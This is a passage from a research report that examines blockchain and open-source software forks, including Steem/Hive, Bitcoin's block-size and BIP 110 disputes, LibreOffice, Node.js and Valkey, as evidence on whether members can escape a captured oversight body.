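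The hostility between the two camps seems to have eased. Dileo and Zignani (2025), in *User Migration in Blockchain-Based Online Social Networks*, found that the split visibly divided how users interacted, but the division gradually faded over the following months. Neither chain drove out the other, and earlier research cited by Ba and colleagues found that Hive kept a substantial share of its active users long afterwards.

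### Both sides confiscate

On 20 May 2020, Steem's new witnesses adopted a hard fork that took tokens worth about $6.3 million from some users who had kept them on Steem, according to Cryptonewz (2020), which reprinted a CoinDesk report. Steemit said malicious accounts had been attacking the chain and the witnesses who helped create Hive had betrayed Steem's token holders. Lawyers for the affected users called the fork a "planned theft" and threatened to sue any exchange that had voted for it.

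Each side had now punished the other in the name of protecting the community. Hive left its opponents' balances out of a new ledger, but they kept their tokens on the old one. Steem's fork took tokens that people already owned. The earlier freeze fell between these two penalties, since it stopped Steemit Inc. from voting with its tokens but did not give them to anyone else.

Buterin suggested that the risk of losing tokens in a fork could deter people from voting for an abuse. Sun's side faced that penalty on Hive, but it could impose the same kind of penalty on Steem, where it chose the witnesses. This exposed users who had spoken out against the takeover and left their tokens on Steem. Their best protection was that they usually had a second set of tokens on Hive, which Sun's side could not touch.

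### Which case is closer to a captured overseer

| | Ethereum, 2016 | Steem, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Did people notice? | Yes, the same day, but some denied that it was theft | Yes, the same day, but each side accused the other |
| What could they copy? | The ledger, which contained the stolen ether | The ledger, accounts and posts, but not the company, its website or the name |
| How many moved? | About 85% of miners | A third of socially active accounts, and just over half of financially active ones |
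| Whom did outsiders recognise? | Mainly the new version, which kept the name and the foundation's support | Both chains found users, but Hive had to establish a new name |
| How long did it take? | 33 days from the theft | 18 days from the takeover |

Ethereum's fork undid a theft. Nobody had captured the miners or the foundation, and the established leaders led the move to the new chain. They had the developers, the name and the public's trust, and the people who wanted to keep the old rules became the breakaway group. The fork is therefore hard to read as evidence that members can escape their leaders. A corrupt foundation proposing a self-serving change would have had most of the same advantages, at least until people realised what it was doing.

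Steem is a much closer parallel to a captured oversight body. Its witnesses were supposed to act for all token holders, and Sun replaced them with people who answered to one large owner. The displaced witnesses then left with the records and resumed their work elsewhere. The staff of a captured testing institute would be trying to do the same, and they should probably expect a result like Hive's, in which many people follow them but many others stay with the familiar name.

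Even so, Steem's witnesses could break away more easily than most overseers could. Their power consisted of producing blocks, which anyone with a server and enough votes could do, so their authority came with the copied ledger. Copying an agency's records would not transfer an inspector's right to enter a factory. Hive could also leave its opponents' tokens out of the copy, but a breakaway regulator can't remove the money or political connections of the people who captured the original.

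Whether Sun broke any rule is also debatable. Steem's rules let anyone with enough tokens choose the witnesses, and only a promise barred voting with the company's tokens. The witnesses had disabled Sun's votes before he misused them, so a user in February 2020 could reasonably have thought that the witnesses were the ones abusing their position. The exchanges' votes made the case against Sun much clearer, and a more patient buyer might have avoided using them.

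The Ethereum split was well known by 2020, but it did not stop Sun. Perhaps Sun doubted that Steem's users could carry out a split of their own, or expected to keep a valuable chain even if some of them left. Either way, the possibility of a fork failed as a deterrent in the case that most resembles capture. It may have deterred takeovers elsewhere that were never attempted and so left no record.

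Two cases are too few to show how often forks succeed or why these two ended differently. Ethereum's fork had the leaders, the name and a popular cause on its side, and there is no third case with only one of these advantages to show which mattered most. Both crises were also sudden and took place on public ledgers, where anyone could watch the ether being drained or count the exchanges' votes. If Sun had quietly bought tokens over five years and replaced one witness at a time, Steem's users might never have all had reason to leave at once.

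## Bitcoin's block size dispute

From 2015 to 2017, Bitcoin's users argued over how many transactions a block should hold. No single crisis united them, and each side said the other had already captured Bitcoin.

Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, limited blocks to one megabyte in 2010. The network adds a block about every ten minutes, so the limit allowed three or four ordinary transactions a second. By 2015 blocks were filling up. Some users wanted larger blocks to keep fees low enough for everyday payments. Others feared that larger blocks would make nodes expensive to run, so fewer people could check what the miners were doing. Lopp (2026), in *BIP-110 Post Mortem*, describes this as a choice between cheap transactions and cheap verification.

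### Two accusations of capture

People who wanted larger blocks accused the developers of Bitcoin Core, the program that most nodes run, of having a conflict of interest. Several leading Core developers worked for Blockstream, a company that planned to sell services built on top of Bitcoin, and critics said it would profit if Bitcoin's own capacity stayed limited. Forum moderation added to the suspicion. A pseudonymous administrator called Theymos controlled the two main Bitcoin forums, and in August 2015 moderators began removing posts that promoted software with a higher block size limit.

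The other side accused miners and large companies, including Bitmain. In April 2017 the Core developer Gregory Maxwell alleged that a hardware maker had a hidden reason to oppose Core's plan for more capacity, because it would disable a shortcut that made mining cheaper. Bitmain said its chips could use the shortcut but denied ever using it on the live network.

Neither accusation meets the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set. The two sides disagreed about what Bitcoin was for, so each could sincerely see the other's policy as a betrayal. The forum moderation is well documented, but it shows control over discussion, not the code. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not Blockstream, paid Core's lead maintainer at the time. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, a study of who can change Bitcoin's rules, makes a more modest charge, that Core's maintainers have little power to impose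 a change but considerable power to veto one.

### Going around the developers

In August 2015 Mike Hearn and Gavin Andresen, two longstanding developers, released Bitcoin XT, an alternative to Core. It would raise the block size limit to eight megabytes and then double it every two years, but only after miners had signalled support in 75% of the last 1,000 blocks. Support for XT never came close to that threshold. Bitcoin Classic followed in early 2016 with a two-megabyte limit and the same threshold, which it also failed to reach.

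Bitcoin Unlimited let each node operator set the largest block they would accept. By the spring of 2017, miners with more than a third of the network's computing power were signalling support for it. About twenty exchanges then announced that if Unlimited split the chain, they would list its coin under a new name and keep the name "bitcoin" for Core's chain. So Unlimited's supporters had lost much of the contest for recognition before any split.

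Lee and colleagues suggested that a large increase in block size produced a lasting fork because smaller increases had offered users too little. But Bitcoin XT, which failed, had the same initial limit of eight megabytes as Bitcoin Cash, which succeeded two years later. The rules for activating each fork probably mattered more. XT's larger blocks required the agreement of three quarters of miners, while the founders of Bitcoin Cash needed nobody's consent.

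Core's developers had their own plan, a soft fork called SegWit. It moved signatures into a part of the block that counted for less towards the limit, which made room for more transactions. To take effect, it needed 95% of the blocks in a two-week period to signal support, so miners with slightly more than 5% of the computing power could stop it. After six months, only about a third of blocks signalled support.

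### How a minority can move the miners

In March 2017 a pseudonymous developer called Shaolinfry proposed a way to bypass the miners, which became Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 148 (BIP 148). From 1 August, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. Supporters called this a user-activated soft fork.

The idea depends on miners having to sell what they earn. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* explains that when a large exchange's nodes reject a miner's blocks, the chain containing those blocks becomes less valuable. A personal node that never receives a payment doesn't have this effect.

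Suppose a bitcoin is worth $2,500 and each block pays its miner 12.5 bitcoins, or $31,250. Users who account for a fifth of that value run BIP 148. If all miners signal, the chain doesn't split and every block still pays $31,250. If most miners refuse, the chain splits. Assuming the price divides in the same proportions, a block then pays $25,000 on the miners' chain and $6,250 on the users' chain. Both chains begin with the same mining difficulty, so a miner who only wants money stays on the miners' chain. The users lose the contest for miners badly, but the miners also lose $6,250 on every block, which they could have avoided by signaling at almost no cost.

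Miners take that loss only if the users hold firm. If miners think there is only a 10% chance that users will, their expected loss is $625 a block. If they are sure the users will give up, they expect to lose nothing by waiting.

Miners who refuse also risk losing their rewards. Because BIP 148 is a soft fork, nodes with the old software accept the users' chain too, and a node follows whichever valid chain has the most computing work behind it. If the users' chain ever overtook the other, those nodes would switch to it and the miners' rewards since the split would disappear. Nodes running BIP 148 would never switch to the miners' chain.

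A single miner cannot protect its blocks from rejection just by signalling, because BIP 148 nodes also reject any block built on top of one that did not signal. The threat therefore works only if most miners start signalling together before the deadline.

The number of users who supported BIP 148 is hard to estimate. Few large exchanges had promised to enforce it. Node counts showed only a small minority announcing support, and Lopp points out that such counts are easy to inflate. The counts could also understate support, because BIP 148 gave nodes 20 weeks to upgrade and *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* puts the median upgrade time at about 40 weeks.

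### The summer of 2017

On 23 May 2017, 58 companies that said they represented 83% of Bitcoin's mining power announced the New York Agreement. Their plan, later known as SegWit2x, was to activate SegWit at an 80% threshold and then raise the block size limit to two megabytes through a hard fork within six months. Core's developers were not party to the agreement, and opponents saw it as a private deal among companies to change everyone's rules.

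The miners then quickly adopted BIP 91, under which they would themselves reject blocks that did not signal for SegWit. It locked in on 21 July, eleven days before the BIP 148 deadline, and SegWit took effect on 24 August.

Lopp argues that 2017 is a poor precedent for user-activated soft forks because BIP 91 headed off BIP 148 before it could split the chain. That is true, but a successful threat need not be carried out, as in Clark and colleagues' game. After half a year of deadlock, the miners finished activating BIP 91 just before the users' deadline, which suggests that the deadline affected at least their timing. They had also been promised larger blocks in return. The record is not enough to separate the two motives, and miners who had given in to pressure would have had good reason to call their decision a compromise.

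Some supporters of larger blocks did not wait for the second half of the deal. In June Bitmain had published a contingency plan for a hard fork in case BIP 148 split the chain. That plan led to Bitcoin Cash, which copied the ledger on 1 August and raised the limit to eight megabytes. Its developers had prepared for a shortage of miners by letting the mining difficulty fall quickly when blocks came slowly. They also required the first block to exceed one megabyte so that old nodes would reject the new chain.

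### SegWit2x

The New York Agreement's hard fork was due in mid-November. Most miners still signalled support for it that autumn, but Core's developers opposed it, and users who did nothing would stay on the old chain. On 8 November, six of the plan's leaders called it off in a public letter. They wrote that they still wanted larger blocks but had not built enough agreement for a clean upgrade.

Traders had given them some warning. The exchange Bitfinex sold contracts for the coin on each side of the expected split, and in the last weeks the SegWit2x contract cost less than a fifth as much as a bitcoin. This is better evidence than a node count because the traders risked money. But the contract paid nothing if no split occurred, so its price depended on both how likely traders thought a split was and how much they expected the new coin to be worth. A price of 17% of a bitcoin could mean that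 traders were certain of a split and expected the new coin to be worth that much, or that they gave the split even odds and expected 34%. The price also gave more weight to richer traders and left out anyone who did not use Bitfinex.

Futures sometimes favoured the challenger over the incumbent. According to Lopp, the fork futures of 2017 showed real demand for larger blocks, so exchanges and miners could see that a new chain was worth the effort to support. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* argues that investors, most of whom do not run nodes, have little influence until a chain splits or a futures market opens, because before then they have no separate coin to buy or sell.

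### What the three coins are worth

In November 2017, days after SegWit2x was cancelled, Bitcoin Cash briefly traded at more than a third of bitcoin's price. Some SegWit2x supporters had evidently moved their money to the existing fork. The high price did not last. In November 2018 Bitcoin Cash itself split, and the breakaway group named its coin Bitcoin SV, for "Satoshi Vision". Lopp notes that billionaires backed both forks, Roger Ver and Jihan Wu of Bitmain for Bitcoin Cash and Calvin Ayre for Bitcoin SV, but that their backing was not enough to get the rest of Bitcoin's users to follow.

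By late 2025 a unit of Bitcoin Cash was worth less than 1% of a bitcoin, and a unit of Bitcoin SV less than 0.1%. The three coins exist in almost equal numbers, so the ratios between their total values are about the same. Anyone who held bitcoins in July 2017 and kept them, along with the new coins from each split, lost nothing from the splits, but people who sold their bitcoins to back a fork did very badly.

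Usage is harder to compare. Bitcoin Cash has usually carried a small fraction of Bitcoin's transactions, and its blocks have mostly stayed well below one megabyte, the limit that led its founders to leave Bitcoin. Bitcoin SV has at times recorded more transactions a day than Bitcoin, but many of them stored data rather than making payments between people.

The low prices do not prove that the large-block side was wrong about payments. Bitcoin's average fee briefly passed $50 in December 2017, roughly as they had warned. Most users still preferred to pay the fee or hold their bitcoins rather than move to a cheaper system with fewer users.

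### Core and Knots

The dispute over what belongs in a block resumed in 2025. People can attach data such as text or images to Bitcoin transactions, including in a field called OP_RETURN. By default, Core's software had relayed these fields only up to 83 bytes, but version 30 in effect removed that limit in October 2025. According to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026), supporters of the change said that miners accepted larger fields anyway, and that people who could not use OP_RETURN would hide data where it burdened the network more. Opponents replied that the change encouraged spam and might fill the ledger with illegal material.

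The default only affects which unconfirmed transactions a node passes on. A block with a larger field is valid either way, so objectors could protest without leaving Bitcoin. They installed Knots, a variant of Core that keeps the old limits. *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Knots grew to 17.4% of the nodes that accept outside connections.

The protest did not keep the data out of blocks. Kumar compared 124,395 blocks with daily records of nodes and found that by 8 May 2026, pools with half the mining power were accepting large OP_RETURN fields, while 69% of nodes still refused by default to pass them on. A transaction can reach a miner through a few willing nodes, or go directly to a pool that accepts it. The large fields earned the pools under 0.1% of their fees, so the pools were not accepting them for the money.

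Kumar's figures seem to partly support both sides' forecasts. In the three months from November 2025, a median of only 68 transactions a month had oversized or multiple OP_RETURN fields, which was hardly a flood. The median rose to 8,466 after half the mining power accepted such transactions, still a very small number for a network that handles millions a month.

### The soft fork of August 2026

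Since node settings could not stop the data, the objectors tried to change the rules for valid blocks. *BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025) proposed a one-year soft fork, based on a draft by Luke Dashjr, the technical chief of the mining pool Ocean. The fork would restore the 83-byte limit and cap most other data fields at 256 bytes. Ohm's main argument was that a miner collects a one-time fee for storing data, while node operators must keep the data forever without payment. Ohm conceded that no rule could stop people from disguising data or breaking it into pieces.

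The proposal needed signals from 55% of blocks. Like BIP 148, it relied on the nodes running it to reject any block that did not signal, in this case from block 961,632. Supporters cited 2017 and expected miners to switch at the last minute.

On 8 August 2026 AntPool, a leading mining pool, mined block 961,632 without the BIP-110 signal. Thirty-six minutes later a small group called Roughnecks produced a rival block with the signal, and the chain split. By the time Roughnecks found a second block, the main chain was five blocks further on, according to the timeline in *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026). Three days later the main chain led by more than 400 blocks.

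| Measure of support for BIP 110 | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest share of reachable nodes running Knots | 17.4% |
| Odds of success on a prediction market | Mostly below 20% |
| Blocks that signalled in the two weeks before the split | 2.53% |
| Mining power left on the new chain | About 0.15% |

The first row is the least informative because many people ran Knots for its settings and may not have wanted a split, and one person can run many nodes. Kumar had to filter out large clusters of nodes that announced the same version from a single network operator. Lopp reports that bets in the prediction market totaled only 4.6 bitcoins.

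Bitcoin's price gives a better idea of why miners ignored the threat. The Block reported no obvious change from about $65,000 on the day. At that price, a miner earned roughly $203,000 in new coins per block. The rebels in the earlier example accounted for a fifth of bitcoin's value and could make each refusal expensive, but here they seem to have accounted for almost none. No major exchange or other large business had agreed to reject the miners' blocks.

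The rebels' copy of the ledger was also less separate from the main chain than it looked. BIP 110 did not prevent payments on one chain from being repeated on the other. *Brainstorming* (2026), a forum thread on monitoring the split, noted that most transactions in the first two blocks of the rebels' chain had already appeared on the main one. Nodes on the two sides gradually disconnected from each other.

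Each side then claimed that its chain was Bitcoin. In the mailing-list exchange *BIP 110*, the developer Murch (2026) wrote that the network had rejected the soft fork and that the minority chain was now a different coin. A supporter objected that an estimated 18,000 nodes were running the new rules. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr called the minority chain the valid Bitcoin and accused the miners of a "hostile hard fork".

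Dashjr's claim added no computing power to the chain. With 0.15% of the miners, the chain would have needed about 25 years to reach its next difficulty adjustment, and the miners who had left could have returned to overwhelm it at any time. The rebels had split off to defend Bitcoin's original purpose, but to keep going they had to replace one of its oldest rules, the method of mining. They changed it at block 961,640 so that existing machines would no longer work on their chain. The first block under the new method had to contain a newspaper headline from 30 August, which shows that the old method had produced eight blocks in about three weeks. The main chain would normally add about 3,000 in that time.

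### Users or the incumbent

SegWit2x is the best evidence that users can check powerful firms. In the mining-capture model of Ferreira and colleagues, a majority of computing power can impose its choice on everyone. The companies behind SegWit2x had most of the miners and many of the largest exchanges and wallets, but they dropped their signed plan, without a court or regulator stopping them, because too few others would follow.

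The other reading is that Bitcoin's name and network effect allow the existing software to prevail over almost any challenger. This explains more of the cases. Core's side prevailed against the volunteers behind XT and Classic, the billionaires behind Bitcoin Cash, and the companies behind SegWit2x. Users did demand a change with BIP 148, but the change was Core's own, and most nodes already had software that could enforce it. BIP 110 used the same mechanism against Core's wishes and failed completely. Its supporters were mostly ordinary people running nodes at home, like those usually credited with the outcome in 2017.

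These readings are compatible in the case of SegWit2x. Its opponents only had to do nothing, and *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* observes that most people are unaware of a proposed change or indifferent to it most of the time. Their inaction stopped a group of powerful firms, but it would also have protected anyone who had captured the system.

An oversight body could use this inertia by making any change apply only to members who actively accept it. Anyone who captured the body would then have to persuade members one by one. This would not have helped in Ethereum's split, where most people followed leaders they trusted. It also doesn't work against a soft fork. A captor with a majority of miners could use one to block certain payments, and most nodes would go along.

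Large intermediaries have also gained influence over which chain counts as Bitcoin after a split. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* quotes the prospectus of BlackRock's Bitcoin fund, which was the largest of its kind when the study appeared. The prospectus lets the fund's sponsor decide in good faith which chain is Bitcoin and give up any coins on the other. Coinbase, an exchange that also stores coins for many institutions, accepts no duty to support a fork. Customers of such firms may therefore be unable to join a breakaway chain, even if they strongly support it.

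## Surveys and counts of forks across many projects

Contested blockchain splits are too rare to show how often people fork to escape whoever is in charge. Open-source software provides many more cases, because its licences let anyone copy a program and develop the copy separately. But the share of these forks that began as disputes over control was about 1% in one sample, 20% in another and 46% in a third.

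### Why the counts disagree

The lowest figure comes from SourceForge, a site that hosted more than 260,000 open-source projects in 2011. In *To Fork or Not to Fork*, Nyman and Mikkonen (2011) searched its project descriptions for programs whose developers called them forks. Of the 381 developers who gave a reason, only four mentioned a disagreement or a breach of trust, far fewer than Nyman and Mikkonen had expected. Almost half wanted to add features or adapt the program to a particular group, such as dance studios or astronomers, and about a quarter wanted to fix the program or make it run on other systems.

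Short public descriptions are poor evidence of whether a disagreement caused a fork. Nyman and Mikkonen found one project whose SourceForge entry omitted a disagreement that it gave elsewhere as its reason for forking. They also note that larger projects often had their own hosting, so the sample may have missed them. Their categories also lower the figure slightly. Five developers forked because the original had become closed or commercial. Nyman and Mikkonen filed these forks under licensing, but someone who leaves for that reason is also escaping the owner's control. Including them would raise the total from four to nine, or 2.4%.

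Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, looked for better-known cases. They went through 1,500 Wikipedia pages, identified 220 forks, and read the projects' websites to find out why each had happened. In 29 cases developers wanted the community to have more say, and in 16 the team had fallen out over something more fundamental than technical matters, together 20% of the sample. Technical reasons were more common, at 27%, but were hard to separate from the others. Robles and González-Barahona classed a fork of the Pidgin messaging program as technical because it began with a request for a resizable text box, though they found that the disagreement was about more than that feature.

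The 46% comes from Robert Viseur's study of 26 larger projects. It represents 12 forks, so classifying three of them differently would change the figure by about 12 percentage points.

All three results could be right. Suppose small projects produce 10,000 forks, 1% of them from disputes over control, and large projects produce 200, 40% of them from such disputes. A survey of every fork would put the share at 1.8%, while a survey of large projects would put it at 40%. An oversight body has a budget, a name and some authority worth fighting over, so the figures for larger projects are probably more relevant to it. Those figures may be too high, though, because a public quarrel makes a fork more likely to get into Wikipedia.

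None of these studies can show how often bad control leads to a fork. They start with forks and look for causes, so they leave out every project whose developers were unhappy but stayed.

### Which forks survive

Robles and González-Barahona found that most forks do not die, contrary to what David Wheeler, a writer on open-source software, had suggested. The table gives their results for the 218 forks in their outcome table, and then for the 174 that were not a response to the original project closing or seeming likely to close.

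| Outcome | All forks | Without responses to a closure |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 (44%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork continued | 65 (30%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original continued | 30 (14%) | 30 (17%) |
| Neither continued | 19 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
| The projects merged | 7 (3%) | 7 (4%) |
| Other | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

In the second group, two thirds of the forks were still active. The bar for "active" was low, since Robles and González-Barahona collected most of their data in August 2011 and counted a project as active if it had shown any activity since mid-2010. Forks that failed early also rarely get a Wikipedia page. The published tables do not compare survival by motive, except for closures, so we can't tell from them whether forks over bad control do better or worse than others.

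Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, give a much larger count that covers projects few people have heard of. They studied GitHub, which replaced SourceForge as the main hosting site around 2012. On GitHub, a "fork" is usually just a public copy of a project, which anyone can make by pressing a button. Many people make one to prepare a change and offer it to the original developers. GitHub held 47 million such copies in June 2019.

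Zhou and colleagues wrote a program to find copies that had become independent projects. It looked for signs such as a new name, contributions from outsiders or more than a year of separate work, then discarded candidates that almost nobody had bookmarked or that had sent 30% or more of their work back to the original. That left 15,306 independent forks, about one copy in 3,000. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand, and 14 looked like mistakes.

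Of the 14,254 forks that began while the original was still active, 51% outlasted it and 44% did not. In the other 5%, both projects stayed active, compared with 55% in the Wikipedia sample. Lasting coexistence, as with Steem and Hive, therefore seems much more common among famous forks than ordinary ones. A fork that outlasted the original did not necessarily defeat it, since most small projects eventually stop.

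### What GitHub changed

Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 18 maintainers. More than half had copied a project only to contribute a change, received a refusal or no answer, and kept working on their own version until other people found it useful. One waited two months for a reply, which came only when the fork was attracting attention.

This means nobody has to persuade a large group to leave on the same day. The founder risks little, and the others can wait until the copy works. The few people who made the sanctioning group succeed in Gürerk's experiment had a similar advantage. Staff at a testing institute could build up a fork gradually only if the institute routinely let outsiders copy and run its tests.

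Programmers also used to disapprove of forking. Robles and González-Barahona quote an old dictionary of hacker slang that called it a "Bad Thing" because it wasted effort and caused bitter arguments over legitimacy. Zhou's interviewees mostly thought well of it, and some maintainers of the original projects were happy to see forks that served different users. But only 7% of the people invited agreed to an interview, and most interviewees had started forks themselves.

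Forks that are easy to make may also be weaker threats. A developer who had to set up a website, a mailing list and a code archive before leaving was plainly serious. One more copy among 47 million gives a project's leaders little reason to worry until other people start using it.

Some things are still hard to copy. Git, the system GitHub runs on, copies the full history of the code, but Robles and González-Barahona point out that bug reports and mailing lists do not come with it. Names, money and equipment may have legal owners. Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing OSS* describes the courts as the last resort for disputes over such assets after a split, though free software projects very rarely go that far.

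Projects also tend to work separately after a fork. Only about 16% of Zhou's independent forks ever exchanged code with the original. Herath and Brilliantov (2025), in *Competing yet cohabiting, building together apart*, found that after a competitive fork few developers coordinated the two projects, and that working code flowed mainly from the original to the fork. A breakaway overseer might likewise still depend on the original body for new test methods.

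### LibreOffice

OpenOffice.org, a free office suite, belonged to Sun Microsystems until the software company Oracle bought Sun in 2010. According to *A brief history of LibreOffice*, a participant's account, the project's most active volunteers began preparing a fork early that year with developers from SUSE, a Linux company. On 28 September they announced LibreOffice and The Document Foundation, a non-profit to hold its assets. They could reuse the code but not the OpenOffice.org name.

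Enough contributors moved to LibreOffice that the change of name did not matter much. *Long-Term Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities beyond a Fork* found no signs of stagnation in LibreOffice after 15 months. The original project languished at another foundation. LibreOffice is still thriving, and Saunders (2026), in *LibreOffice project and community recap*, reports 9.4 million downloads of version 26.8 in its first eight weeks.

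*Today, we are celebrating sixteen years of LibreOffice's independence* (Vignoli, 2026) credits a structure that prevents any single company from controlling the community. But by then the foundation's members were accusing one another of capturing it, and *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026) gives both sides. In January 2026 the board adopted bylaws that required members to resign if their employer was involved in a legal claim with the foundation, and barred them from reapplying for at least three years. By April the foundation had removed about 30 people linked to Collabora, a company whose staff had written 43% of the previous year's changes to LibreOffice. Those removed included seven of the ten most prolific core developers still active, by Collabora's count, as reported in *LibreOffice Drama* (It's FOSS).

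The foundation said Collabora's people on an earlier board had made decisions in the company's interest and put the foundation's charitable status at risk. Thorsten Behrens, a former board member who now works for Collabora, called the removals a power grab by an unpopular board ahead of elections. The board's term had expired in February, and the election was still overdue in April. The foundation would not publish the audits it cited, so outsiders could not check its case.

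Collabora responded with a fork of its own. By July, *Collabora Office 26.04 Takes On Open Source's Office Disrupter Wannabes* (Hall, 2026) was comparing the new suite with LibreOffice. *State of the Project* (Vignoli, 2026) reports that the foundation's staff made 41% of the changes to LibreOffice in the year to September, while seven companies together made 37%. Collabora's share had evidently fallen, partly because the foundation had hired more developers.

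The 2010 fork freed LibreOffice from a corporate owner, but it also created a foundation that someone could capture. In 2026, each side could sincerely say it was defending the project from the other. The losers could still copy the code and continue elsewhere, but they lost their votes in the foundation they had helped to build.

### Node.js and Redis

In another fork, the contributors who left later returned on better terms. Node.js runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. In late 2014 several of its leading contributors, frustrated with slow releases and with the control held by its corporate sponsor, Joyent, copied the code and started io.js under a technical committee. During 2015 the two sides agreed to reunite under an independent foundation, and that September they released a joint version. The contributors got the more open governance they wanted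 and regained the Node.js name. Node.js now belongs to the OpenJS Foundation, which brought several JavaScript projects together in 2019.

Clark and colleagues' game implies that Joyent should have given in before the contributors left, because it needed them and they had somewhere to go. Joyent probably did not believe they would leave, or that others would follow. The two projects later reunited, which is unusual, as only 3% of the forks in the Wikipedia sample ended in a merger.

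In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a database that many websites use for fast storage, replaced the software's permissive licence with terms that stopped cloud providers from freely selling Redis as a service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a fork based on the last freely licensed version. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) counted 29 regular contributors to Valkey in its first six months. They came from 10 companies, and 18 of them had previously contributed to Redis.

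In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence option, stricter than the licence it had used before 2024. Its chief executive wrote that the 2024 change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had damaged the company's relationship with its community. Redis therefore seems to have welcomed losing some users, as Hirschman's monopolist does, but regretted losing others. The fork, Valkey, continued as a separate project.

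Valkey could start so quickly because large companies stood to lose money under the new licence. Honest inspectors who broke away from a captured regulator would rarely have such sponsors, except among the firms they inspected.

### Why blockchains split less often

In 2017, the year Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin, CoinDesk published a column describing forks as "a bloodless, 21st-century form of secession". *Disruptive Secession Displaced* (2026) argues that forking has become less available as an option as networks have matured. It draws on a dated record of forks in the largest networks and a family tree of which networks copied code from which. It attributes the change to the growing share of a network's value that depends on outsiders who will support only one chain.

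Stablecoins are the clearest example. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Suppose an issuer has $1 million in the bank and has issued 1 million tokens. A split in the blockchain duplicates the ledger, so there are now 2 million tokens, but the bank account still holds $1 million. The issuer can redeem the tokens on one chain in full, and those on the other become worthless.

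The damage spreads to other programs on that second chain. A borrower might have put up 150 stablecoins as security for a loan of ether worth $100. If the stablecoins are worth nothing, the borrower has no reason to repay, and the lender loses the ether. This happens to every such loan at once, so a fork can leave these lending programs insolvent even if it copies them perfectly.

Ethereum's switch away from mining in 2022, the Merge, shows how much power this gives to issuers. Some miners planned to keep the old system running on a separate chain. About five weeks before the switch, Circle, the issuer of one of the largest stablecoins, announced that it would "fully and solely support" the new system, and its larger rival Tether also backed the change (Fortune, 2022). Blockworks' *Stablecoins Will Only Have Value on PoS Ethereum Post-Merge* included a forecast that the value of other applications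 would follow the issuers. The miners launched their chain anyway, but it has remained tiny. Most of Ethereum's developers and users also wanted the Merge, so the miners would probably have struggled even without the announcements.

*Disruptive Secession Displaced* also points to specialised investments and to services that commit themselves to one chain. A company that has built its business around Ethereum's main chain, for example, would have to rebuild part of it or persuade its partners to move as well. In the paper's account, a network's own institutions help to create the cost of leaving. This is worrying in the case of capture, because a captor could gain by encouraging outsiders to build things that work only on the captured chain. In the earlier worked example, each unit of value that leavers could not copy let the captor take one more unit.

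The decline may be partly because dissatisfied people have other options. They can copy a network's code and start with an empty ledger, or build a secondary network on top of the existing one, with some rules of its own. Some independent blockchains have become secondary networks of a larger chain, as Celo did with Ethereum in 2025. These options help people who want new features more than people who want to remove a captor, because the main ledger stays under the same control.

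Competition may also put pressure on those in charge. *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders* describes how Bitcoin and Ethereum change in response to rival networks as well as through internal procedures. If users can easily sell their tokens and move to a rival, a network's leaders might behave well even if nobody could successfully split the chain.

### Threats that leave no fork to count

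A fall in the number of forks is therefore as ambiguous as silence in Clark and colleagues' game. Leaders may fear a fork, or they may know that nobody can carry one out, and counting more projects will not show which is true.

The forks that take place are also biased evidence of how well the threat of forking deters leaders. Many happen because leaders underestimated the threat or did not mind losing people, so a collection of forks includes many cases where deterrence failed and none where it fully worked.

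Nyman and Lindman (2013) argue that the mere possibility of a fork affects how people govern a project. Peterson makes a similar case in *Governance without rules* (2019), drawing on experience as a lawyer at the software company Red Hat. Zhou's interviews offer some direct support. One maintainer tried to respond to problems promptly and accept other people's changes, partly to reduce their need to fork. This account matches what the theory predicts, but it comes from one person on a small project and concerns helpfulness more than abuse of power.

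Better evidence would come from watching how leaders behave when forking becomes easier or harder.

| What to observe | If the threat was restraining leaders | If the threat was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forks beforehand | Few | Few |
| Response to serious complaints | Leaders often give way | Leaders usually ignore them |
| Conduct after forking becomes harder | It gets worse | It changes little |
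| Conduct after forking becomes easier | It changes little | It improves, or people leave |

The change would have to come from outside the dispute. The arrival of a large stablecoin on some blockchains but not on similar ones would be a better test than GitHub's arrival, which made both copying and complaining easier. Researchers could check whether insiders on the affected chains then began to charge higher fees or reject more proposals from other users. The comparison could still mislead, because issuers choose chains that are already doing well.

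A researcher could also search public archives for every open threat to fork a set of projects, including those that nobody carried out, and match each with a similar complaint that contained no threat. If leaders changed course more often after the threats than after the other complaints, that would be reasonable evidence that threats matter. This method would miss private warnings and leaders who behaved well enough that nobody complained.

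For an oversight body, the simplest method may be a confidential survey, done in advance, that asks staff, members and funders whether they would support a breakaway body after a specified abuse. It could also ask the leaders how many they think would do so. If 60% of the staff said they would but the leaders expected 5%, the threat of a breakaway would be real but would not yet restrain the leaders.

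## Breakaway bodies in public health, sport and computer security

Anyone can copy LibreOffice and use the copy immediately, without approval from governments or insurers. People who rebuild an oversight body can take their expertise and procedures with them, but they still need other institutions to recognise the new body. For example, American insurers pay for the vaccines that a federal committee recommends, and boxers reach the Olympics through a federation that the organisers accept.

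### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

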